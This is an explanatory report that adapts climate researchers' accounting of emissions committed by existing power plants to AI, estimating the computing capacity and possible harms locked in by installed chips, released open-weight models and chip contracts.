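# Estimating the AI risk already locked in by built datacenters and released model weights

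## Committed emissions and the basic terms of AI computing

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide (CO2) that existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings will release over their remaining lives if their owners keep running them as usual. Climate researchers first estimated the worldwide total in 2010 to find out how much future warming would come from equipment that people had already bought. Companies have similarly committed to artificial intelligence (AI) by filling large buildings with specialized computer chips, signing contracts for more, and publishing finished AI models that anyone can copy. Estimating the capabilities and harms that follow from those decisions requires similar accounting, and the carbon method has been in use long enough for its weaknesses to be apparent.

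### A device that runs for five years

*Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014) explains the method with an imaginary device that runs for five years and emits one unit of CO2 each year. Ordinary emissions statistics record one unit a year. Commitment accounting counts all five units in the year the device starts, then tracks how many it has emitted (realized commitments) and how many are still to come (remaining commitments). After three years, three units are realized and two remain.

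The booked total is a forecast, and it changes if the device runs for a shorter or longer time than expected. As Davis and Socolow write, "'Committed' does not mean inevitable." If the owner shuts the device down after four years, the remaining commitment drops to zero and the total falls to four units. If the device is still running in year six, the total rises to six.

The method uses four facts about each device: the year it started, its expected lifetime, its yearly emissions and, if it has closed, the year it closed. Coal plants built between 2000 and 2012 emitted an average of 1,090 kilograms of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Their average capacity factor was 44%, meaning they produced 44% of the electricity they would have produced at full power around the clock. One gigawatt (GW) of such plants therefore emits about 4.2 million tonnes a year (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.44 × 1.09 tonnes),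 or about 170 million tonnes over 40 years. Every six gigawatts of new coal capacity thus adds roughly one billion tonnes, or one gigatonne (Gt), of committed emissions.

Adding up all devices shows whether the stock of remaining commitments is growing. New devices raise it, and so do old ones that run past their expected retirement. Actual emissions lower it, because they turn a remaining commitment into a realized one, and early closures lower it too. Davis and Socolow divide the net change by the year's actual emissions and call the result the commitment ratio, R:

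R = (new + late − realized − early) / realized

Suppose a small world starts one device every January, and each device runs for five years and emits one unit a year. Once five are running, the world emits five units a year and adds five units of committed emissions, so R is 0. In a year when it starts two devices, it adds ten units and emits six, so R rises to about 0.7 although emissions have risen by only one unit. If it starts none, the four running devices emit four units, no new commitments are added, and R is −1. If an owner also scraps a device with two years left at the end of that year, R falls to (−4 − 2)/4, or −1.5. R can be below −1 only when early closures remove more committed emissions than all additions contribute.

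Around 2011, the world's fossil-fuel power plants added 21 Gt of new commitments a year and emitted 12 Gt a year. The late and early terms were negligible, so R was about 0.8. (In one sentence of the paper the divisor is new commitments, but only realized emissions give the published value.) R was 1.7 in 1971 and fell to 0.4 by 1994 before rising again. Over the two decades to 2011, it averaged −0.3 in the United States and 3.1 in China. The global stock of remaining commitments did not shrink in any year after 1950.

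### The estimates

*Future CO2 emissions and climate change from existing energy infrastructure* (Davis, Caldeira and Matthews, 2010) gave the first global estimate of committed emissions. It put the total for all existing fossil-fuel equipment, from power stations to cars, at 496 Gt of CO2, with a range of 282 to 701. Every such estimate depends on a cut-off assumption, which specifies what stops on the date of the estimate while everything else continues. In this case, no new emitting devices are built, and existing ones run for their normal lifetimes. Nobody expected construction to stop, but the assumption separates emissions due to past investment from those due to future investment.

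Davis and Socolow then counted only power plants, using records of about 92,000 generators. Plants built since 1950 had emitted 322 Gt by 2012 and were expected to emit another 307 Gt. Coal plants accounted for two thirds of these future emissions, and plants in China for 42%. The stated range of 192 to 439 Gt comes from changing the assumed lifetime of every generator from 40 years to 30 or 50, and does not account for errors in the emissions data. The database gave each plant's emissions for only 2004 and 2009, and Davis and Socolow applied one year's figure to the plant's whole life, an assumption they call arbitrary.

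*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed count of all sectors, as of the end of 2018. Its estimate is 658 Gt of CO2: 358 from electricity, 162 from industry, 64 from transport and the rest mostly from buildings. The range, 226 to 1,479 Gt, is much wider than the earlier ones because Tong and colleagues varied lifetimes (20 to 60 years) and capacity factors (20% to 80%) together. They concede that the low end is probably uneconomic for owners who want to recover their investment.

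Power plants that were planned, permitted or under construction would have added another 188 Gt. This part of the total is much less certain than the rest, because a cancelled proposal produces no emissions, whereas somebody has to close an operating plant at a loss. Two earlier studies, using data from 2016, had put the commitment from proposed coal plants at about 150 and 210 Gt. Two years later, Tong and colleagues found only about 100 Gt, mainly because developers had cancelled many projects.

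Later work has updated the coal share. In *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression*, Edianto, Trencher and colleagues (2023) calculated that the world's roughly 2,000 GW of coal plants and 450 GW of new construction would together emit 278 Gt if they all lasted as long as coal plants typically do.

### How long plants last

The assumed lifetime affects the result more than any other input. Davis and Socolow ran their 2012 estimate with five different lifetimes, and for each they also calculated how wrong it would have been for plants that had already closed.

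| Assumed lifetime | Remaining commitments in 2012 (Gt CO2) | Added for plants that closed later than assumed (Gt) | Subtracted for plants that closed earlier (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98 | 98.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 years | 192 | 42.9 | 2.5 |
| 40 years | 307 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| 50 years | 439 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 60 years | 578 | 0.2 | 23.4 |

Tripling the assumed lifetime from 20 to 60 years multiplies the remaining commitment almost sixfold. The commitment depends on the years a plant has left, which for a 15-year-old plant is 5 under the shortest assumption and 45 under the longest. The 20-year assumption also counts no future emissions from plants already older than that. The two right-hand columns compare the assumed lifetimes with the historical record. A 20-year life would have needed a correction of 98 Gt for plants that kept running past that age, which is strong evidence against it.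 At 40 years the corrections are small and partly cancel.

The 40-year lifetime was based on 5,841 generators with known start and retirement dates. Their median age at closure was 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. These medians are biased downward because the sample leaves out old plants that are still running, which is a reason to round up. Owners usually close a plant because its running costs, its revenues and the price of a replacement make closure the better financial choice, and seldom because it has broken down. A "lifetime" in these estimates therefore summarizes past economic decisions.

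Those decisions vary a good deal by country. Cui, Hultman and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals*, give an average retirement age of 46 years for coal plants worldwide but 24 in China, where the government had pushed small, dirty plants to close to improve local air quality. Edianto and colleagues trained a statistical model on 1,697 recently closed coal units and applied it to 6,541 units in operation or under construction. The model forecasts that 63% of them will close before they reach 40, which would cut their emissions by 38% compared with historical lifetimes. Nearly half of those units are Chinese, though, and it is far from certain that China's large modern plants will close as early as its small ones did. In the United States, by contrast, the model forecasts that 95% of coal capacity will run beyond 40 years.

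Events in 2025 fit the American half of that forecast better than the Chinese half. Nearly 70% of the coal units scheduled to retire that year stayed open, according to *The world is using less coal, even as it builds more* (2026), Global Energy Monitor's summary of its annual plant census. American owners had planned to retire 8.5 GW, but they retired 2.6 GW, postponed 4.8 GW and dropped their plans for the remaining 1.1 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 ...* (2026). Some of the delays came from emergency orders by the Department of Energy, so government orders can increase the "late" term in the formula, which was negligible in 2011. In November 2026 the department issued its seventh order for one Michigan plant, after a federal appeals court had vacated an earlier one. The plant's owner has spent more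 than $300 million keeping it open, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (2026).

A plant can stay open without emitting much. Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*, found that two of six American plants that the department ordered to delay retirement generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. Worldwide, coal capacity rose by 3.5% in 2025 while the electricity generated from it fell by 0.6%. Lempriere (2026), in *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025*, attributes this mainly to record wind and solar output, which left coal plants running less often. Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026) describes coal capacity as increasingly a form of "system insurance" and lists 97.4 GW of new coal plants in 2025. At the average of the 2000s, those plants would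 commit the world to about 16 Gt, but if they run half as much, they would commit it to half that amount.

Plants have lately stayed open longer than planned and run less, so the two main assumptions have been wrong in opposite directions. Tong and colleagues calculate that extending or shortening plant lifetimes by five years changes their total by 70 to 100 Gt, and that a change of nine percentage points in the capacity factor has about the same effect.

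### From tonnes to degrees

Adding up tonnes of CO2 gives an estimate of warming, because global temperature rises nearly in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, by roughly 0.4 °C per 1,000 Gt. Each additional tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but this is roughly offset because the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of each additional tonne emitted. The year in which a tonne is emitted therefore has little effect on the eventual warming. At this rate, the 658 Gt expected from existing equipment would add about a quarter of a degree.

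The proportion also yields a carbon budget, the total that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. In 2019 the budget for 1.5 °C was 420 to 580 Gt, less than existing equipment alone would emit over its normal lifetime. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C, and the project's (IGCC) key findings put the remaining budget at 130 Gt from the start of 2026. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 Gt for that year. At that rate, the remaining budget would last about three years.

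Similar estimates of committed emissions can support different conclusions. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming* (Smith et al., 2019) appears to contradict Tong and colleagues' paper from the same year, yet its figure for power plants, 94 billion tonnes of carbon or about 345 Gt of CO2, is within 4% of Tong's 358 Gt. Smith and colleagues ran the emissions through a simple climate model and argued that aggressive cuts in other warming pollutants could still limit warming to 1.5 °C, while Tong and colleagues compared total CO2 emissions with a carbon budget. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the rest of the world does while existing equipment reaches the end of its life.

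Climate scientists use "commitment" in other senses too, and these differ in what stops on the starting date. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Designing Buildings' *Climate change commitment* reprints, defines the constant-composition commitment as the warming still to come if the make-up of the atmosphere stayed fixed. Temperatures would go on rising for a long time, because the oceans warm slowly. To hold the atmosphere fixed, however, people would have to keep emitting as much CO2 as oceans and land absorb. The zero-emissions commitment is the warming that follows if emissions cease altogether. Absorption then lowers the concentration of CO2 while the oceans catch up, and for CO2 the two roughly balance, so that little further warming follows. (The glossary also has a constant-emissions commitment, in which emissions continue at a steady rate.)

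The infrastructure commitment that Davis and his colleagues introduced is different because its inertia comes from money and habit. The IPCC glossary calls climate change commitment in general "unavoidable", a word that suits the heat capacity of an ocean much better than a power station, which can be shut down. Readers need to know which definition a figure for "committed" warming uses, since a world that stops all emissions today and one that only stops building power plants differ by hundreds of gigatonnes of emissions.

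### What it costs to close something early

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) measures the price of avoiding committed emissions as an "unlocking cost", the tax per tonne of CO2 at which it pays to scrap a working device and replace it with a low-carbon one. The calculation compares the full cost of the new device, including construction, with only the cost of continuing to run the old one, which is mostly fuel. It leaves out the cost of building the old device because that money can't be recovered.

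Coal plants have an estimated unlocking cost of about $30 per tonne. Under a tax at that rate, a plant that emits 1.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour would pay roughly $33 more for each megawatt-hour, so a replacement would break even if its full cost were $33 per megawatt-hour above the coal plant's running cost. The estimate is $20 per tonne for gas plants and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars, although cars last a fraction of the time that power plants do. An asset's lifetime therefore doesn't determine its unlocking cost. A coal plant will emit for decades if nobody intervenes, but replacing it early is fairly cheap. With a car, it is usually better to wait until it is scrapped and then replace it with something else.

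Tong and colleagues reached a similar ranking using a cruder measure, the value of the equipment. Power stations and industrial plants accounted for 519 of the 658 Gt but only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion in emitting equipment, or roughly $10 of equipment per tonne. For transport the figure was above $200. Neither measure covers all the reasons a plant stays in operation. Erickson and his co-authors count political influence, subsidies and consumer habits as a further dimension of lock-in, but they had only market share as a rough proxy for it. Their dollar figures are also eleven years old, and cheaper wind and solar power will have lowered the price of unlocking coal in many places.

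### Chips, models and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most chips used for AI descend from graphics processors. Operators install them by the thousand in datacenters, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the machines. The installed stock is all the chips at work in datacenters on a given date. It excludes chips that have been sold but not yet switched on, just as a count of existing power plants excludes those under construction. "Compute" means both the calculating work that AI needs and the capacity of hardware to do it.

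Chips differ greatly in speed, so computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by the number of chips. One H100e is the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022 and that can perform about 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second at the precision usual for AI. A newer chip that is two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. The unit is rough because memory and the links between chips also affect how much useful work gets done. A datacenter with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts of power, including cooling and networking.

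An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer splits the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and produces the answer one token at a time. To train a model, developers start with random weights, have the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Further training trains the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

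Simple rules of thumb give the compute needed to train and run a model. Training takes about six operations per weight per token of text, and running the model takes about two, if it uses all its weights for every token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would finish the training in about 26 days. A 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations, which is a quarter of a second on one chip at the same efficiency, though in practice it usually takes more chip time. About 90 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training did.

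A given set of weights has to be trained only once. At two bytes each, the 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive, although running the model at that precision takes the memory of at least three H100s. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers keep their weights private and run the model for customers on chips they own or rent, so they can change it or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines.

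## What would count as a commitment in AI

As of December 2026, no published estimate applies commitment accounting to the capabilities or harms of AI. The closest proposals borrow other parts of carbon policy. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests tradable permits for compute used in large training runs, which would limit future activity without estimating what existing hardware will do. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction from commitment accounting, spreading the emissions from training a model over all the requests it later serves. The formulas below are therefore new. They are adapted from Davis and Socolow, and nobody has checked them against a historical record.

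Installed chips, published weights and signed contracts for future computing capacity each need their own inventory. Private weights don't need one, since the developer can delete them and the chips that run them are already counted.

Each inventory could yield an estimate of computing capacity, capability (what tasks the models can do) or harm, with more uncertainty at each step. Estimating capacity mostly means counting machines. Capability also depends on how good the training methods are, and harm depends on what people do with the models and how well others defend themselves. AI has no equivalent of the roughly constant rate that converts tonnes of CO2 into degrees of warming, and even Christoph, who wants to regulate compute, warns that "Compute is not harm".

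### Chips

The formula for chips is close to the one for power plants:

committed compute = number of units × remaining life × share of time used × probability of still running

If units are measured in H100e and life in years, the result is in H100e-years. One H100e-year is the computation one H100 chip does by running continuously for a year.

The number of units is the easiest input to estimate, though operators seldom disclose it. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a site's electrical power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then infers how many chips that power could supply. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI defines an H100e by the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. That is about twice the chip's speed with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the earlier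 examples.

Remaining life is more disputed. Nvidia defends an industry estimate of four to six years, while critics quoted by SpaceDaily say two or three is realistic. Some hardware has lasted longer than the critics' figure. Goedecke points to the American supercomputer Summit, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia chips from 2018 to 2024. But a chip, like a coal plant, can stop being worth running long before it breaks. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much. A power shortage can therefore lead operators to retire working chips early, though a shortage of new chips would lead them to keep old ones longer.

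Electricity use is the best available proxy for the share of time that chips are in use. Epoch AI finds that the average power draw of large AI datacenters is typically 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Idle chips also draw some power, so the share of time spent on useful work may be lower.

The probability of still running accounts for breakdowns. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. If nobody replaced the failed chips, 91% would be left after one year and 62% after five, an average of about 80% over those five years. "Remaining life" in the formula must be based on the age at which an owner would retire a working chip, because using an average lifespan that already includes breakdowns would subtract them twice.

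### Weights and contracts

A file of weights has no remaining lifetime to put into that formula. Bashir and colleagues write, "A model does not wear out"; people stop using it when something better comes along. They list commercial deployments of 13 to 25 months, but those figures are little help in estimating how long open-weight models stay in use. The 14 months they give for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, measures the time to its deprecation or a successor's release, and neither event removes the copies people have already downloaded.

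Weights therefore need a sum with no end date. If each year's use is a fraction k of the previous year's, then:

committed use = first-year use × (1 + k + k² + …) = first-year use / (1 − k)

If use halves every year, total use is twice the first year's. If it falls by only 10% a year, the total is ten times the first year's, and if it never falls, the total grows without limit. An estimate of harm should count only the use that people could not have got from another model or tool, which is the idea behind marginal risk. That part may shrink quickly even while total use grows.

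Neither k nor first-year use is easy to observe. Bashir and colleagues suggest download counts and surveys, which give only the order of magnitude, and think that total use of an open model may never be measurable. A release does lock in access to the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that many of the usual access restrictions become obsolete once the weights are public. But published weights add no compute, because they run on chips that are either already in the inventory or in personal computers, so their use should not be added to the chip total.

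The chip formula can also be applied to a contract for future capacity by multiplying the result by the probability that the contract is fulfilled. Suppose a cloud company agrees to install 50,000 H100e that will last five years, with the same adjustments for usage and failure as above (70% and 80%). The chips would supply 140,000 H100e-years. If the contract has a 70% chance of being fulfilled, it counts for 98,000 H100e-years. A more careful version would give separate probabilities to late delivery, partial delivery and cancellation.

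A contract to rent chips that are already running adds no capacity, though it makes the chips more likely to stay in use. Its terms can also change while the chips keep running. Microsoft still hosts OpenAI's models, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud after the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

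### What stops on the cut-off date

Chips train new models, which bring in money for more chips and help researchers find better methods, whereas a power plant does not design its successor. An estimate of what today's chips will lead to therefore needs a cut-off assumption, or it would soon include the whole future of AI. At least four cut-offs are plausible, and they differ greatly in what they assume keeps running.

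| Cut-off assumption | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | Growth of the installed stock | Training, better methods, releases, new leases of existing chips |
| No new training runs | Development of stronger models through training | Chip deliveries, wider use of existing models, release of finished ones |
| No new releases | Publication of weights and launch of new products | Training, internal use, chip deliveries, use of downloaded copies |
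| No new contracts | New orders and leases | Deliveries under signed contracts, training, releases |

"No new chips" is the nearest equivalent of the carbon assumption. The commitment ratio for hardware falls to −1, but capability may keep rising. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could still have developed under various compute limits, and concluded that such limits alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". An estimate with this cut-off therefore needs a separate assumption about how much software can improve the performance of the same chips. It also needs a rule on whether spare parts count as new chips.

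Under "no new training runs", the hardware commitment can keep growing fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers and assumes that installed compute doubles every six months throughout. If chips last five years, those added each year will deliver over their lifetimes about seven times the compute that the entire stock delivers that year. This gives a commitment ratio of about 6, compared with 0.8 for power plants around 2011. In Gan's example, the weaker country initially needs 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years of pause, it needs less than six months, although neither country's models have improved.

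Gan also separates two sources of danger, and this cut-off applies to them differently. "State hazard" is the monthly chance of catastrophe from having a model in use, and "step hazard" is the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in training ends the step hazard but leaves the state hazard, which continued safety research can reduce. Gan's main scenario assumes that each accounts for half of the total danger.

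Bashir and colleagues point out that developers often keep adjusting models after release, so any ban on training also needs a definition of training. It needs a duration as well. When a ban ends, progress could resume at its old rate, or developers could quickly reach the level they would have reached without the ban. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between these two possibilities. If developers mostly catch up, a temporary ban reduces the commitment by much less than its length suggests.

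"No new releases" stops even less development. As AI Impacts notes, developers who learn mainly from training can still find out how to build more powerful models. "No new contracts" is the weakest of the four in the short run, because companies would keep receiving chips they had already ordered.

### Certainty tiers and double counting

Carbon estimates keep proposed plants apart from existing ones, and an AI estimate can similarly sort computing capacity into four tiers:

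- Operating: the chips are running.
- Under construction: building or installation has begun, or the chips have arrived but are not yet running.
- Contracted: somebody must supply or pay for the capacity, but work on the site has not begun.
- Announced: there is a public plan and nothing more.

Capacity belongs only in the highest tier for which it qualifies. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that 25.3 GW of datacenters of all kinds are under construction in the Americas and that customers have committed to 88.9% of that capacity. Adding separate totals for construction and contracts would therefore count about 22.5 GW twice. A single site can also span two tiers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska datacenter had 199,000 H100e in operation in September 2026 and projects 904,000 for the third quarter of 2028. Only the first figure belongs in the operating tier. The site's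 power is projected to grow by just two thirds over that period, so much of the increase in computing capacity must come from more efficient chips, some of which may replace those now running.

Stalled projects need to be removed from the announced tier regularly. Global Energy Monitor classes a proposed power plant as shelved after two years without action and as cancelled after four without progress, and the same rule would suit datacenters.

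Giving each tier a probability is harder than sorting projects into tiers. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a February estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis, which sells its own datacenter forecasts, objects that Sightline's figure for total planned American capacity is off "by multiples". But SemiAnalysis also reports that one site for the cloud company Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline. Projects already under construction can also open late. According to Latitude Media, the developer QTS was still building about a quarter of its nearly 5 GW of planned capacity after promising to open it by the end of 2025.

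Leasing can also lead to double counting. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the same chips may appear in Nvidia's sales, a cloud company's investment plans and an AI developer's list of contracts. An estimate can avoid this by counting each chip once, at the site where it runs, and labeling it with its owner and user. For example, Epoch AI's records list SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 datacenter and Anthropic as its user. Its chips belong in the world total once, and a table of compute by user should list them only under Anthropic. Such tables will have gaps, because companies often keep secret who rents which part of a site.

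Site records alone are not enough to calculate the world total. Epoch AI estimates that its datacenter database covers 46% of deployed AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Chip sales data cover more, but adding them to the site records would count every known site twice.

### A site with 100,000 H100e

Colossus 1 reached this size in September 2024, so the example is realistic, although it assumes a new site. The inputs become less reliable further down the table.

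| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 100,000 H100e | Count or satellite-based estimate |
| Remaining life | 5 years | Assumption; published claims run from 2 to 6 |
| Share of time used | 70% | Middle of the range for power draw |
| Probability of still running | 80% on average | One failure rate, with no replacements |
| Useful speed per H100e | 4 × 10^14 operations a second | Assumed 40% efficiency with 16-bit numbers |
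| Growth in task length relative to compute | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| Share of compute for answering users | Half | Guess |
| Answers that lead to serious extra harm | One in a trillion to one in a billion | Guess |

Multiplying the first four inputs gives a central estimate of 100,000 × 5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 280,000 H100e-years. With a two-year life and 60% use, the site would supply about 110,000. With a six-year life, 80% use and prompt replacement of every failed chip, it would supply 480,000. The central estimate amounts to about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, enough to train the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example almost 400 times.

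The site's output depends on how its owner divides up that work. If all the chips spent their first six months on a single training run, they could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, 70 times as many as the earlier example needed. One measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the ratio of growth in time horizon to growth in compute will stay the same as in the past, and estimates it from OpenAI's models. If the smaller model had a time horizon of one hour, a ratio of 1 would give the new model a horizon of 70 hours, and a ratio of one half would give it about 8. Even a well-measured ratio would be hard to apply to a single site, because methods improved while compute grew, so the ratio also includes gains from better methods.

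To estimate harm, suppose half of the five-year total goes to answering questions with the smaller model. That is enough for about 18 trillion answers of 500 tokens each, or fewer in practice, since answering is usually less efficient than training. If one answer in a billion leads to a serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, the site's commitment is 18,000 such harms. At one in a trillion it is 18, and a more accurate chip count would barely narrow that range.

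This multiplication suits harms that are frequent and separate. For a single catastrophe, Gan's monthly hazard works better. A constant hazard of 0.1% a month, again a guess, gives a probability of about 6% over five years. That risk comes from the model, so if ten sites run the same model, adding 6% for each site would count one catastrophe ten times.

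## How much computing capacity is already committed

Extending the single-site calculation to the whole world requires a count of all AI chips, but chip companies seldom disclose how many they sell, so Epoch AI infers the number from company accounts and other clues. It estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which roughly 12 to 16 million were running. If recent growth rates continue, between 31 and 42 million will be running at the end of 2026.

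### From chips sold to chips running

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales for the five large chip designers, using methods that vary by company. For Nvidia and AMD, it takes reported revenue, estimates how much came from each chip model, and divides by that model's price. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips at about $43,000 each in the third quarter of 2025. A B300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so this one product added 1.37 million H100e in three months. Google keeps the volume of its own chips, called TPUs, secret, so the paper estimates what Google pays its supplier Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For the Chinese company Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures.

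Most of the resulting estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed more about its volumes. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total. The total is steadier than the estimates for individual chips because Nvidia, whose sales are the best documented, accounts for about two thirds of it.

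Some of the AI chips already sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips still have to be built into servers, shipped and installed. If that takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes six months, the figure is 12 million. Both cases come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also reports that the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. That favours the higher figure, although it doesn't cover the time chips spend with server assemblers. The lag matters because the total tripled in a year, so three months' sales made up a fifth of everything ever sold. The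 4 to 8 million H100e sold but not yet running belong in the "under construction" tier.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold annual growth in computing capacity. Applying that rate to the 2025 figures gives about 52 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 and 31 to 42 million running. Site records give a similar figure for running compute. The 99 datacenters in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* have 15.7 GW of power capacity for computing equipment, and the five largest hold about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt. At that density, all 99 would hold 17 million. If they account for 46% of the world's running compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the world total is 37 million. This is more a consistency check than independent evidence, because estimating the 46% share requires an estimate of the world total.

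Some published figures need more care. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 sites account for 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed compute. This implies a total of 44 million H100e in July, but some of those sites were still under construction. A *New York Times* article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, puts the number of AI chips at 20 million in July 2026 and forecasts that it will double every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. However, designers had already shipped about 20 million physical chips by late 2025, and the nine-month doubling time applies to the computing capacity added each quarter. The number of chips should grow more slowly because each generation is faster than the last.

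Those quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's TPU deliveries, however, doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly half of all five designers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025, which Voronoi's *Ranked* puts at about 4.5 million.

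### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies only a little over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Without those, Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a middle estimate of 660,000 for smuggling, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate brings China's share to about 9% of the world total, which roughly reconciles the two figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because so much about them is secret. Even so, the gap between the two countries is large. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis,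 the world's largest site, has 1.475 million H100e, more than all Chinese companies had openly acquired by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. These five companies will therefore decide when to retire most of today's chips.

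The owners rent out some of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that two of their tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, used 15–20% of the running total at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta included, the share was probably below half. The rest of the chips rank posts and advertisements on social media, run open-weight models and serve many smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have expanded their computing capacity five- to sevenfold by renting all the other chips, even if no one had made more. An estimate of committed capacity does not show who will have the compute.

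### How long chips stay in use

Large owners generally spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years in their accounts. A $30,000 chip reduces profit by $5,000 a year if its cost is spread over six years, but by $10,000 a year if it is spread over three, so companies have a motive to choose the longer period. The accounting period doesn't determine how long the chip is used, since the owner may scrap it after three years and write off the remaining cost, or run it for eight.

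Critics who expect chips to last only two or three years have to base their case mainly on economics, because breakdowns alone are unlikely to end chips' lives that early. At the 9% annual failure rate in Meta's study, more than half of all chips would still work after seven years. For half to fail within three years, the annual rate would have to be about 21%, and for half to fail within two, about 29%. Failures may well become more common as chips age, though, and one company's experience is thin evidence.

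If the owner has power to spare, a chip is worth keeping on as long as it earns more than its running costs, because the purchase price, around $25,000 for an H100, is already spent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year of continuous running costs about $1,000. Staff, repairs and space cost extra, but the chip still doesn't have to earn much to be worth running.

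The choice between keeping and replacing old chips changes when a site has no spare power, the situation Princeton CITP describes. Leading chips deliver about 40% more computation per watt each year. After five years, a new chip can do more than five times as much work with the same electricity, so an owner who keeps the old ones gives up over four fifths of the compute the site could provide. Whether replacing them pays then depends on the price and availability of new chips.

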